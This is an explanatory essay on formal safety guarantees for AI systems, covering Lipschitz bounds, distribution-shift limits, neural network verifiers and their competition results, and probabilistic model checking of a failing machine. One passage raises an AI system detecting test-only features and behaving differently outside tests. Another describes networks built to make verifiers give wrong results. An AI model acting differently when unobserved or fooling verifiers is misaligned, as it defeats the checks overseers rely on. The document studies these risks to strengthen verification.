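Suppose a network sets the pump's flow for patients of 30 to 150 kg, the flow must not exceed 10 ml an hour, and L is 0.2 ml an hour per kilogram. The engineers test every whole number of kilograms, which takes 121 tests. Every weight in the range is within half a kilogram of a tested one, so its flow is within 0.1 ml an hour of a tested flow. If no tested flow exceeds 9.9 ml an hour, no flow in the range exceeds 10, so the 121 tests cover all of the infinitely many weights in the range.

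*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) uses this method to extend a condition from a grid of points to every state of a controlled system. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) points out that the tests are not enough without a safety margin, such as the 0.1 here. A finer grid allows a smaller margin but needs more points. The number of points also grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the pump's network had six inputs and the engineers tried 121 values of each, they would need about 3 trillion tests.

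The method works, but Dalrymple's argument still applies, because saying that L is valid is a claim about every pair of inputs. Measuring how much the output changes between tested points gives only a lower limit on L. Proving an upper limit is hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard even for two-layer networks of a common type, so no known method is fast for all of them. For three-layer networks, even approximating that value within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

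Methods that need less computation multiply together limits for the separate parts of the network, but the product can be too large to be useful. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained small language models with a proved L. To match the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model with 145 million parameters, they had to accept an L of 10²⁶⁴. When they kept L below 10, accuracy fell to 21%. The model with the larger L seemed to behave much more smoothly in practice than its L implied, but a guarantee has to use the proved figure.

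Aguilar Martín proved that if two models each have a constant of at most L and differ by η at one point, they differ by more than ε everywhere in the model's range within a distance of (η − ε)/2L from that point. A smooth error therefore covers a region that random tests have a chance of hitting. A system with a sudden jump, such as the cart stopping dead at the wall, has no finite L, and the resulting error can be confined to an arbitrarily small region. The tests certified part of the cart's state space against smooth errors, but only about 2% of the planner's queries fell in that part.

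### A limit on how much conditions change

Another reply concerns probabilities rather than individual cases. A test record may still be informative when conditions change, as long as they don't change too much. Suppose that no situation, or set of situations, is more than K times as likely in use as in testing, and that the system's chance of failing in any given situation stays the same. Then

P(failure in use) ≤ K × P(failure in testing)

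This holds because each situation contributes its probability times the chance of failure there to the total probability of failure, and no contribution grows by more than a factor of K. Statisticians call K a bound on the *density ratio*. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) gives the corresponding result for the error rate of a learned classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) traces the assumption to work by Cortes and colleagues in 2010.

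By the rule of three, a million tests without a failure give an upper limit of three in a million on the probability of failure. If K is 1,000, the limit in use is 1,000 times higher, or 0.3%. Lowering the limit in use to one in a million would take three billion tests without a failure.

The formula partly explains why variety matters in CoinRun. If 2% of the test levels have a randomly placed coin and every level in use has one, K is 50, so a failure rate of 0.1% in testing means a failure rate of at most 5% in use. If no test level has a coin away from the right-hand end, no finite K exists and the tests give no limit on the failure rate in use. Likewise, a pump trial that included no children gives no limit on the pump's failure rate in children.

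K also has to account for anything that selects the situations, such as a planner or an attacker. When the wall is at its farthest, about one random run in 417 touches it, but the planner hits it in every episode, so K is at least 417. An attacker who knows the 64-bit program's bad input raises that input's probability from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to 1, so K is at least 2⁶⁴ and the formula gives a limit far above 100%. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI systems to create new situations. They also raise the possibility that a system detects features found only in tests and behaves differently without them, in which case the situations that matter never occurred in testing.

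Like L, K is a claim about every case. It is sometimes easy to defend, for example when a hospital knows how its mix of patients differs from the trial's, but much harder for events so rare that nobody has recorded how often they happen.

### Reasonable belief without proof

People trust untested cases all the time. For example, they rightly cross bridges under combinations of traffic and wind that no engineer ever tried. If "ruling out" a failure means having good reason to dismiss it, then induction from experience often rules failures out, and Dalrymple is wrong to say "only".

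His claim is best read as one about guarantees, but even guarantees depend on experience. Dalrymple and colleagues accept both empirical and theoretical arguments in a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough). They mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4%. That understanding consists largely of general laws about loads and materials, which also apply to bridges not yet built. But engineers believe those laws because of experiments. A proof that a bridge will stand uses the laws as premises, so it is only as reliable as the induction from those experiments.

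How much this concession matters depends on why the untested cases might differ from the tested ones. An attacker searches for a classifier's weak points, and a planner may find a model's errors without anyone intending it, whereas nothing searches for the combination of wind and traffic that would bring down most bridges. Induction from random tests is much weaker evidence when something is searching for failures. It is also weaker when the tolerated probability of failure is one in a million or less, because few people can justify that much confidence in an assumption they have never checked.

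### At most p, for every starting condition

A bound on the probability of failure may seem to abandon the demand for a statement about every case, since it allows some runs to fail. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme combines the two. It objects that evaluations and red-teaming, in which skilled users try to provoke unsafe answers, cannot cover every prompt or every larger system that users may build around a model. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee over an infinite family I of plausible starting conditions:

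for every condition C in I, P(unsafe run, starting from C) ≤ p

The probability covers what happens by chance during a run, and "for every" covers how the run starts.

A limit that holds for every starting condition is stronger than a limit on the average. Suppose the pump has only two starting conditions, a patient above 40 kg and a patient of 40 kg or less. It never gives the heavier patients an overdose, but it gives the lighter ones an overdose with probability 1/1,000. In a hospital where one patient in 1,000 is in the lighter group, the average probability is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the pump meets an average limit of one in a million. If the hospital moves the pump to a children's ward where every patient weighs less than 40 kg, the probability rises to one in 1,000.

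The pump fails Dalrymple's version of the requirement from the start, because its figure for lighter patients is 1,000 times too high. A pump that met this version would stay within one in a million on any ward, because an average cannot exceed the largest figure it includes, so nobody would have to estimate how the mix of patients might change. Similarly, the 64-bit program easily meets a limit on its average failure rate, but it fails the stricter requirement if each input counts as a starting condition, because its probability of failure is 1 for one input.

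Training can also aim for a good average score or for a good score in every condition. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in mazes where a simulated mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, and training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner, and does so perfectly, loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop with that policy. Training can instead minimise the largest *regret* in any maze, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible score in that maze. A policy within 0.01 of the best result on this measure also scores within 0.01 of the best possible average on any mixture of the mazes.

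In their experiments, regret-based training methods misgeneralized less often than the standard method, but still did sometimes. The theorem also requires that the set of mazes include some with the cheese outside the corner, and that the training reward be correct in those mazes. It doesn't cover kinds of maze outside the set.

The bound must hold for every condition in the family, so the worst condition determines it. If the family includes even one condition in which the pump cannot be safe, such as a mislabelled vial, the bound gives no useful guarantee for the others. The modeller has to decide which conditions to include and which events to treat as random. Treating an event as random is safest when its frequency is well known and nobody can choose whether it happens.

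Tests alone can hardly establish such a guarantee. If each starting condition requires three million treatments without a failure, testing the 121 whole-number weights from 30 to 150 kg would take 363 million treatments and still leave the weights in between untested. Covering infinitely many conditions requires a proof, either of the bound itself or of something like a Lipschitz constant that extends the results from the tested conditions to the rest.

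## What has been proved about neural networks for all inputs in a set

Suppose the pump's neural network sets the flow from the patient's weight w, in kilograms, and has only two neurons. Each is a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The flow in millilitres an hour is

flow = 2 + 0.1 × ReLU(w − 50) − 0.1 × ReLU(w − 100)

Patients up to 50 kg get 2 ml an hour, the flow then rises with weight, and from 100 kg it stays at 7 ml an hour. A reader can see from the formula that the flow never exceeds the limit of 10. A network with thousands of neurons is too complex to check by reading, so a verifier needs a mechanical method that covers every weight from 30 to 150 kg at once.

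### Bounding the output

The simplest method, *interval propagation*, replaces each number with a range. If w lies between 30 and 150, then w − 50 lies between −20 and 100, and the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 100. By the same steps, the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 50. The largest flow these ranges allow is 2 + 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 0, or 12. This calculation covers every weight from 30 to 150 and is sound, since the true flow can't leave the computed range. But 12 is above the limit of 10, so the calculation doesn't prove that the pump stays within the limit.

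The bound is loose because the ranges don't reflect that both neurons depend on the same patient's weight. The figure of 12 combines the first neuron's output for a patient of 150 kg with the second neuron's output for a patient of at most 100 kg, but a single patient can't have both weights.

*Branch and bound* splits the range wherever the bound is too loose, then calculates again for each part:

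| Weight (kg) | First neuron | Second neuron | Largest possible flow (ml an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 150 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 50 | 12 |
| 30 to 100 | 0 to 50 | 0 | 7 |
| 100 to 150 | 50 to 100 | 0 to 50 | 12 |
| 100 to 125 | 50 to 75 | 0 to 25 | 9.5 |
| 125 to 150 | 75 to 100 | 25 to 50 | 9.5 |

The first split is enough to prove that the flow never exceeds 9.5 for the lighter patients, and the second is enough to prove it for the heavier ones. The three parts created by these splits cover every weight in the range, so the limit holds for all of them.

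Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Using the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second gives

flow ≤ 2 + (w − 30)/12 − 0.1α(w − 100)

The right-hand side is a straight line in w, so it is largest at 30 or 150 kg. With α = 5/6 it is about 7.8 at both ends, which proves the property without any splitting. The leading program, α,β-CROWN, searches for good lines of this kind on a graphics processor and combines them with branch and bound (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

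### Why no known method is always fast

A verifier can also divide the problem into cases by whether each neuron is on (its input is positive) or off. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the output is a linear function of the input and easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let the verifier rule out most combinations in large groups, though not for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete.

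The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle has many true-or-false variables and many clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is broken and 0 otherwise. Two more neurons per variable can check that its value is exactly 0 or 1. Some input passes all the checks exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a method that does.

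This result concerns the worst case. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Three programs solved all 100 of these problems.

### From aircraft to image classifiers

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One of the ten properties they checked requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Because the inputs are physical quantities, such a property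 can cover a whole region of situations. But it concerns only one piece of advice at a time, and doesn't show where the aircraft ends up after following several pieces of advice in a row.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three programs settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

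Kaulen and colleagues give these results for α,β-CROWN in 2025, where "settled" means that it found either a proof or a counterexample:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
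| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 cases, or 95%. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 and PyRAT third with 2,092. The tiny sentence classifiers account for 40% of the cases, and without them α,β-CROWN's share falls to 92%. For several image sets, the people who proposed them had also removed cases that a simple method could prove. The percentages therefore measure progress on a chosen set of problems, not the share of properties a verifier could settle for a typical network.

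The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's calculation fixed. The vision transformers are over 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN did not resolve more than a third of their cases. Transformers multiply varying quantities together and use curved functions, and both are harder to bound than a ReLU.

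The main track grew to 3,373 cases in 2026, and VGG-16 was still the largest network. α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

### Can the proofs be trusted?

The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. But the organisers usually learn that a claimed proof is wrong only if another program finds a counterexample. For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team contributed 50 cases, each with a hidden counterexample. NeuralSAT wrongly reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the test.

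SobolBox, another competitor, samples a network's inputs, searches around the most promising ones, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound". On the sentence classifiers, the organisers rejected 403 of its 1,031 answers when they allowed for tiny rounding errors in the counterexamples. Most of the rejected answers were claims that a property held, so a deliberate search had missed hundreds of violations in networks with only 30 inputs.

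Because a verifier may have bugs, it can produce a certificate, data that a small, simple program can use to check the result. Certificates can be very long. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) shortened them by 37% to 82% and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Kaulen and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require certificates for every claimed proof.

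### Which inputs the proofs cover

Most proofs about image classifiers concern *local robustness*. They start from one image x₀ that the network classifies correctly, and show that

for every image x in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε, the network gives the same answer

The usual ε is very small. At 2/255, each colour value may change by up to two of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum, a change people can hardly see.

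Networks with even these modest guarantees are less accurate than ordinary ones. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to be easy to verify on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness at 2/255 for 66.0%. For another network, at 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% correctly but have no such proofs.

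A new photograph is almost never within 2/255 of one in the test set. The 66% is therefore still a test result, although each test covers a small neighbourhood instead of a single image. It applies to new photographs only if they come from the same distribution as the test set.

To prove that a driverless car recognises every pedestrian, somebody would have to define the set of all images that contain one. No such definition exists, and this is the main reason for training a network on examples in the first place. Several of the competition's problems use a substitute:

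- A generative network draws a road scene from five numbers, one of them the distance to the car ahead. The property is that a second network's estimate of the distance stays close to the number supplied. A proof covers every image the generator can draw within the chosen ranges, but no real scene that it can't draw.
- A detailed 3D scan of a room shows how an image changes as the camera moves. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees.
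- A language model converts many rewordings of a sentence into lists of 30 numbers, and the property covers the smallest box that contains them all. The box may leave out other rewordings, and it includes points that match no sentence. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 647 of 1,080 boxes, but some of them may correspond to nothing a person could write.

Each substitute set makes a proof possible, but relying on the proof means assuming that the set resembles the one people care about, much as relying on a bound on the probability of failure means assuming that the world model is accurate.

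### Proofs from an understanding of the network

The methods described so far treat a network as a long formula. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead worked out how small transformers do their task and based the proofs on that explanation. They trained the transformers to pick the largest of K numbers and proved lower bounds on accuracy, the share of all possible inputs that a model gets right.

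For a short list, a computer can try every input. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but about 10³⁶ lists of twenty, which is too many to try. A proof can be much shorter if it uses knowledge of how the model works. For example, if the model gives larger numbers more weight and copies the number with the most weight, the proof can examine pairs of numbers instead of whole lists.

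Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies with a computer's help and tested them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and explanations more faithful to the model gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that any explanation leaves out small deviations that follow no pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst about each of them, so the errors add up. The interval calculation for the pump was loose for a similar reason, since it assumed the worst about each neuron separately.

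Wu, Jaburi and colleagues extended the approach in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025). Their networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran about three times faster than trying every input.

Current language models are far larger than anything in these experiments. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by today's standards, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the transformers in the competition, and the largest open models have over a trillion. The properties would also be harder to state, because nobody has a formula for "instructions that would help someone build a weapon", whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. The sentence classifiers avoid both problems because the proof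 covers only a 4,000-parameter network that takes the language model's output as its input.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

Many verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first gives 1. The program that runs a network can therefore violate a property that was correctly proved for the exact formula.

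*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) showed that floating-point error can make a proof of robustness wrong for the network as it actually runs. Jia and Rinard took images for which a verifier had proved a network robust, and found permitted changes that altered the running network's answer. They also built networks designed to make another kind of verifier give wrong results.

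The same problem affected the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. For 2026, the organisers settled on one version of the software that decides such cases. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts repeatable but can't make them independent of the software and hardware.

A margin between the proved bound and the limit often solves the problem. The pump's proved bound of 9.5 is half a millilitre below the limit, far more than any rounding error in such a small network. Rounding errors can accumulate in a large network, so the verifier has to include them in its bounds. PyRAT does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

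### The undecidability objection

A more fundamental objection is that verifying programs is impossible in general. *Rice's theorem*, proved in 1953, states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. "Never causes harm" seems to be such a property.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems that check programs. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is safe. They require an AGI to solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once.

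Let A be a system that checks whether programs always stop, and let G be this program:

1. G asks A whether G always stops.
2. If A answers yes, G runs forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

A "yes" from A would be false, so a safe A never outputs one, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can reach this conclusion by the same argument, but A can never output it.

The 2026 version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, calls the first property "accuracy" instead of "safety". It also extends the theorem to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and to the other properties that Rice's theorem covers. The difficulty remains even with a time limit. For any number of steps T, a person can prove that some program will not stop within T steps, while a deterministic, accurate and trusted system needs almost T steps to reach the same answer.

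Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the pump's network or to ACAS Xu. The units of a fixed ReLU network have finitely many on-off combinations, so a computer can always decide whether a property like those above holds over a bounded range of inputs, though this may take too long to be practical. Undecidability matters once an AI system writes and runs programs.

Even then, engineers can avoid having to decide about every possible program by building systems in a form that a verifier can handle and refusing to use any system it can't prove safe. For example, the Linux operating system lets users load small programs into its core but rejects any that its verifier can't show to be safe, including some that are harmless. Rice's theorem allows such a verifier because it can answer "not proved", and so do Panigrahy and Sharan's definitions. If A answers "don't know" about the harmless program G, engineers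 lose the use of G but don't approve a dangerous program. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

This reply refutes the claim that verification is impossible in principle, but it helps only if the systems the verifier accepts are capable enough for people to use them instead of unverified ones. We can't tell from the theorems whether they will be. The results for neural networks are discouraging so far, because the CIFAR-10 networks lost a lot of accuracy in exchange for guarantees about nearly invisible changes.

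Rejecting unproved systems also doesn't fix a faulty specification. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. A system can then pass the verifier and still cause a harm that the specification omits. Young proposes adding physical limits that hold whatever the software does. On the pump, one such limit would be a tube too narrow to carry more than 10 ml an hour.

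## How a probabilistic model checker bounds the chance of failure

A proof that the pump's network never sets a flow above 10 ml an hour does not account for chance events, such as a sensor failing, that also affect whether a patient gets an overdose. Bounding the probability of an overdose therefore requires a model that includes these events. If the model has finitely many states, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability of failure starting from each state.

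### A machine that can fail

Suppose a machine does a job that takes about 100 hours. Its model has four states: Working, Degraded, Finished and Catastrophe. Each step is one hour.

| Present state | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Working | none to choose | Degraded 0.0001, Finished 0.01, Working 0.9899 |
| Degraded | continue | Catastrophe 0.01, Working 0.99 |
| Degraded | repair | Catastrophe 0.001, Finished 0.999 |

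A run that enters Finished or Catastrophe stays there.

If only one action were available in Degraded, this would be a *Markov chain*, which is a set of states with a probability P(s, s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′. These probabilities depend only on the present state, so the machine is as likely to degrade in its 500th hour as in its first. To represent wear, the modeller would have to include the machine's age in the state.

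The choice between continuing and repairing makes the model a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Its probabilities P(s, a, s′) also depend on the action a, and the choice of action is nondeterministic. The operator's policy may depend on the whole history of the run. Fixing a policy removes the nondeterminism, so every event has a definite probability.

The *reachability probability* of Catastrophe is the probability that a run ever enters that state. Engineers can write a limit on it in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), a formal language for requirements:

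P≤0.0002 [ F catastrophe ]

F stands for "finally" and means "at some point in the run". Hartmanns (2021) explains in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* that the P operator requires the limit to hold under every policy. Replacing F with F≤24 would limit the requirement to the first 24 hours.

PRISM and Storm, two of the most prominent model checkers, are both open-source. Engineers usually describe the model in PRISM's own language, which Storm also reads. With the states numbered 0 to 3 in the order above, the machine takes three lines:

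```
[work]     s=0 -> 0.0001:(s'=1) + 0.01:(s'=2) + 0.9899:(s'=0);
[continue] s=1 -> 0.01:(s'=3) + 0.99:(s'=0);
[repair]   s=1 -> 0.001:(s'=3) + 0.999:(s'=2);
```

### The worst choice and the best

Let w be the probability of an eventual catastrophe from Working, and d the probability from Degraded. A working machine can reach Catastrophe only by degrading, now or later, so

w = 0.0001 × d + 0.9899 × w

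which simplifies to w = d/101. The value of d depends on the operator:

- An operator who always continues gives d = 0.01 + 0.99 × w. Solving the two equations gives d ≈ 0.0101 and w ≈ 0.0001.
- An operator who always repairs gives d = 0.001 and therefore w ≈ 0.00001.

The worst-case probability is about 0.0001, so the machine meets the limit of 0.0002 whatever the operator does. Deciding by coin toss each time gives a probability of about 0.000055, and repairing only on weekdays also gives one between the two extremes. For this kind of question, there is always a policy that reaches the maximum and depends only on the current state, so the checker doesn't have to examine more complicated ones.

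The bound has to be the worst-case figure, as with the pump's button presses. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) calls this the standard assumption in verification, whereas someone planning what to do would look for the best policy. The same calculation can help with both, since a checker can report which policy produced the maximum, in this case "always continue". If the designers then make the machine start a repair automatically, the model no longer includes that choice and the bound falls to 0.00001.

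The worst case can be too pessimistic because the policy can use everything in the state, including facts that the real operator can't see. Volk and colleagues illustrate this with a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. In their variant, somebody secretly steals fruit before the game starts. Players who can see what is left win with probability 0.666 at best, and players who can't see it win with probability 0.660. An upper bound that assumes full information is still valid for a less informed operator, but it may be higher than necessary. Tightening it is difficult because no algorithm can solve the problem exactly for every model with hidden information.

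### How value iteration can stop too early

The machine has only two policies of the simple kind, so we can solve the equations for both. A model with 1,000 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such policies. *Policy iteration* starts with one policy, solves its equations, switches to a worse action wherever there is one, and repeats until there are none. If it starts with "repair", it switches to "continue", because continuing would raise d from 0.001 to about 0.01, and then stops because no action is worse. *Linear programming* writes the problem as a list of inequalities and finds the smallest numbers that satisfy them all.

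Most tools use *value iteration*, which according to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) copes better with large models. It starts with w and d at zero and keeps recalculating them from their previous values:

new w = 0.0001 × d + 0.9899 × w

new d = the larger of 0.01 + 0.99 × w (continue) and 0.001 (repair)

After k rounds, w is the highest probability of a catastrophe within k hours. For a requirement with a 24-hour deadline, the answer after 24 rounds is therefore about 0.00002. Without a deadline, the values keep rising towards the true ones, and the program usually stops when they barely change from one round to the next.

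| Round | Working | Degraded | Largest change in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 0.000063 | 0.01006 | 0.0000004 |
| 460 | 0.000099 | 0.0101 | 0.00000001 |

Suppose the program stops once no value changes by more than 0.00001. It stops after round 2 and reports a probability of 0.000001 from Working, a hundredth of the true figure. If the requirement were a limit of 0.00005, the program would wrongly report that the machine meets it.

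The changes are small because the machine rarely leaves Working in any one hour. Each later round adds less than a millionth, but hundreds of them add up to the missing 0.000099. A stricter tolerance of 0.000001 barely helps, since the program still stops by round 3 with a result of at most 0.000002. Measuring each change relative to the value works much better. With a relative tolerance of one in a million, the program runs for about 920 rounds and ends up 0.01% too low, which is still 100 times the tolerance.

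The same thing happens in real tools. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP whose true answer is 0.75. With a tolerance of one in a million, both returned 0.7248. Hartmanns and Kaminski note that the tolerance generally has no formal relation to the error in the final result. They add that value iteration converges fast enough on most case studies people have tried, although researchers have also found the problem in benchmarks and real applications.

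A safety claim needs an upper bound on the probability of failure, so the direction of the error matters more than its size. Value iteration from zero approaches the true probability from below, so it gives only a lower bound, wherever it stops.

### Three ways to get an upper bound

*Interval iteration* does the calculation twice, once starting from zero and once with w and d starting at 1. The second calculation approaches the true values from above, so they always lie between the two results, and the program can stop when the gap is small enough. For the machine, the gap after k rounds is exactly 0.99ᵏ, the probability that a run of the machine has not yet ended. The upper value for Working first falls below 0.0002 in round 917, which proves the requirement.

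Interval iteration can be slow. It took about 300,000 rounds on Quatmann and Katoen's example, and Hartmanns mentions a benchmark with just 41 states that takes 7 million.

*Sound value iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen's own method, gets an upper bound from the run that starts at zero. Suppose the operator always continues. After 100 hours, a run that started in Degraded has reached Catastrophe with probability 0.01006 and is still undecided with probability 0.366. Let u be the higher of the two unknown probabilities, which here is the one from Degraded. The undecided runs can add at most 0.366 × u, so

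u ≤ 0.01006 + 0.366 × u

and therefore u ≤ 0.0159. From Working, the probability of a catastrophe within 100 hours is 0.000063, so the total is at most 0.000063 + 0.366 × 0.0159, or about 0.0059. Interval iteration's upper bound at that point is still 0.37.

| Round | Lower bound for Working | Upper bound, interval iteration | Upper bound, sound value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
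| 100 | 0.000063 | 0.37 | 0.0059 |
| 460 | 0.000099 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |
| 917 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

The advantage is usually smaller than in this example. In Quatmann and Katoen's experiments, sound value iteration was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

Hartmanns and Kaminski's *optimistic value iteration* picks a candidate upper bound and then tests it. It runs ordinary value iteration until the usual stopping rule applies, adds a small amount to each value, and recalculates once more. If no value rises, the candidate is a proven upper bound. After round 2, adding 0.00001 gives 0.000011 for Working and 0.01001 for Degraded. Recalculating raises both, so the candidate fails and the program goes back to improving its lower bounds. From round 231 onwards, adding the same amount would pass the test and prove an upper bound of about 0.0001001.

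When the lower bounds are already good, as they usually are, the guess adds little time. On the full orchard game, Volk and colleagues measured 0.015 seconds for ordinary value iteration and 0.018 seconds for the optimistic version. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), compares the main algorithms on three sets of benchmarks. It recommends value iteration, including the optimistic version, as a default, though other algorithms do better in particular settings. In the worst case, policy iteration and value iteration take exponential time, while linear programming takes polynomial time.

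Loops can keep the bounds in interval iteration from converging. Suppose the operator could also leave a degraded machine switched off indefinitely. This action leads from Degraded back to Degraded with probability 1, so the upper bound for Degraded stays at 1. The upper bound for Working then never falls below 0.0099, even though leaving the machine off never leads to failure. Model checkers therefore search the model for sets of states that a policy can stay in forever, called *end components*, and merge each set into a single state before iterating. Sound value iteration needs the same preparation, which takes extra memory.

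### Certificates

All these methods run inside large programs, and people have found bugs in model checkers (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025, *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*). To guard against such bugs, model checkers can supply certificates, as neural network verifiers do. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the test from optimistic value iteration to check a certificate that lists one proposed value for each state. If one worst-case update raises none of the values, they are all upper bounds.

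For the machine, a certificate could propose 0.00011 for Working, 0.0102 for Degraded, 0 for Finished and 1 for Catastrophe. Checking it takes three calculations:

| State and action | Proposed value | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.00011 | 0.0001 × 0.0102 + 0.9899 × 0.00011 ≈ 0.0001099 |
| Degraded, continue | 0.0102 | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00011 ≈ 0.0101 |
| Degraded, repair | 0.0102 | 0.001 |

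Neither action raises the value for Degraded, the value for Working falls slightly, and the values for the two final states stay the same. The probability of a catastrophe from Working is therefore at most 0.00011, within the limit of 0.0002. The values that ordinary value iteration reported after round 2 fail the same check, because the update raises the value for Working from 0.000001 to about 0.000002.

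The check works because raising the inputs to an update never lowers its outputs. Value iteration starts from zero, so its values begin at or below the proposed values. After one update they are still no higher than the updated proposed values, which the check has shown to be no higher than the originals. The same argument applies to every later update, so value iteration stays at or below the proposed values. Since it converges to the true probabilities, they can't exceed the proposed values either.

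Lower bounds need more data than upper bounds. If every state has the value 1, including Finished, an update changes nothing, but 1 is a false lower bound, even though it is a true (if useless) upper bound. Chatterjee and colleagues' certificates for lower bounds therefore also contain a step count for each state, which shows that the failure states can be reached.

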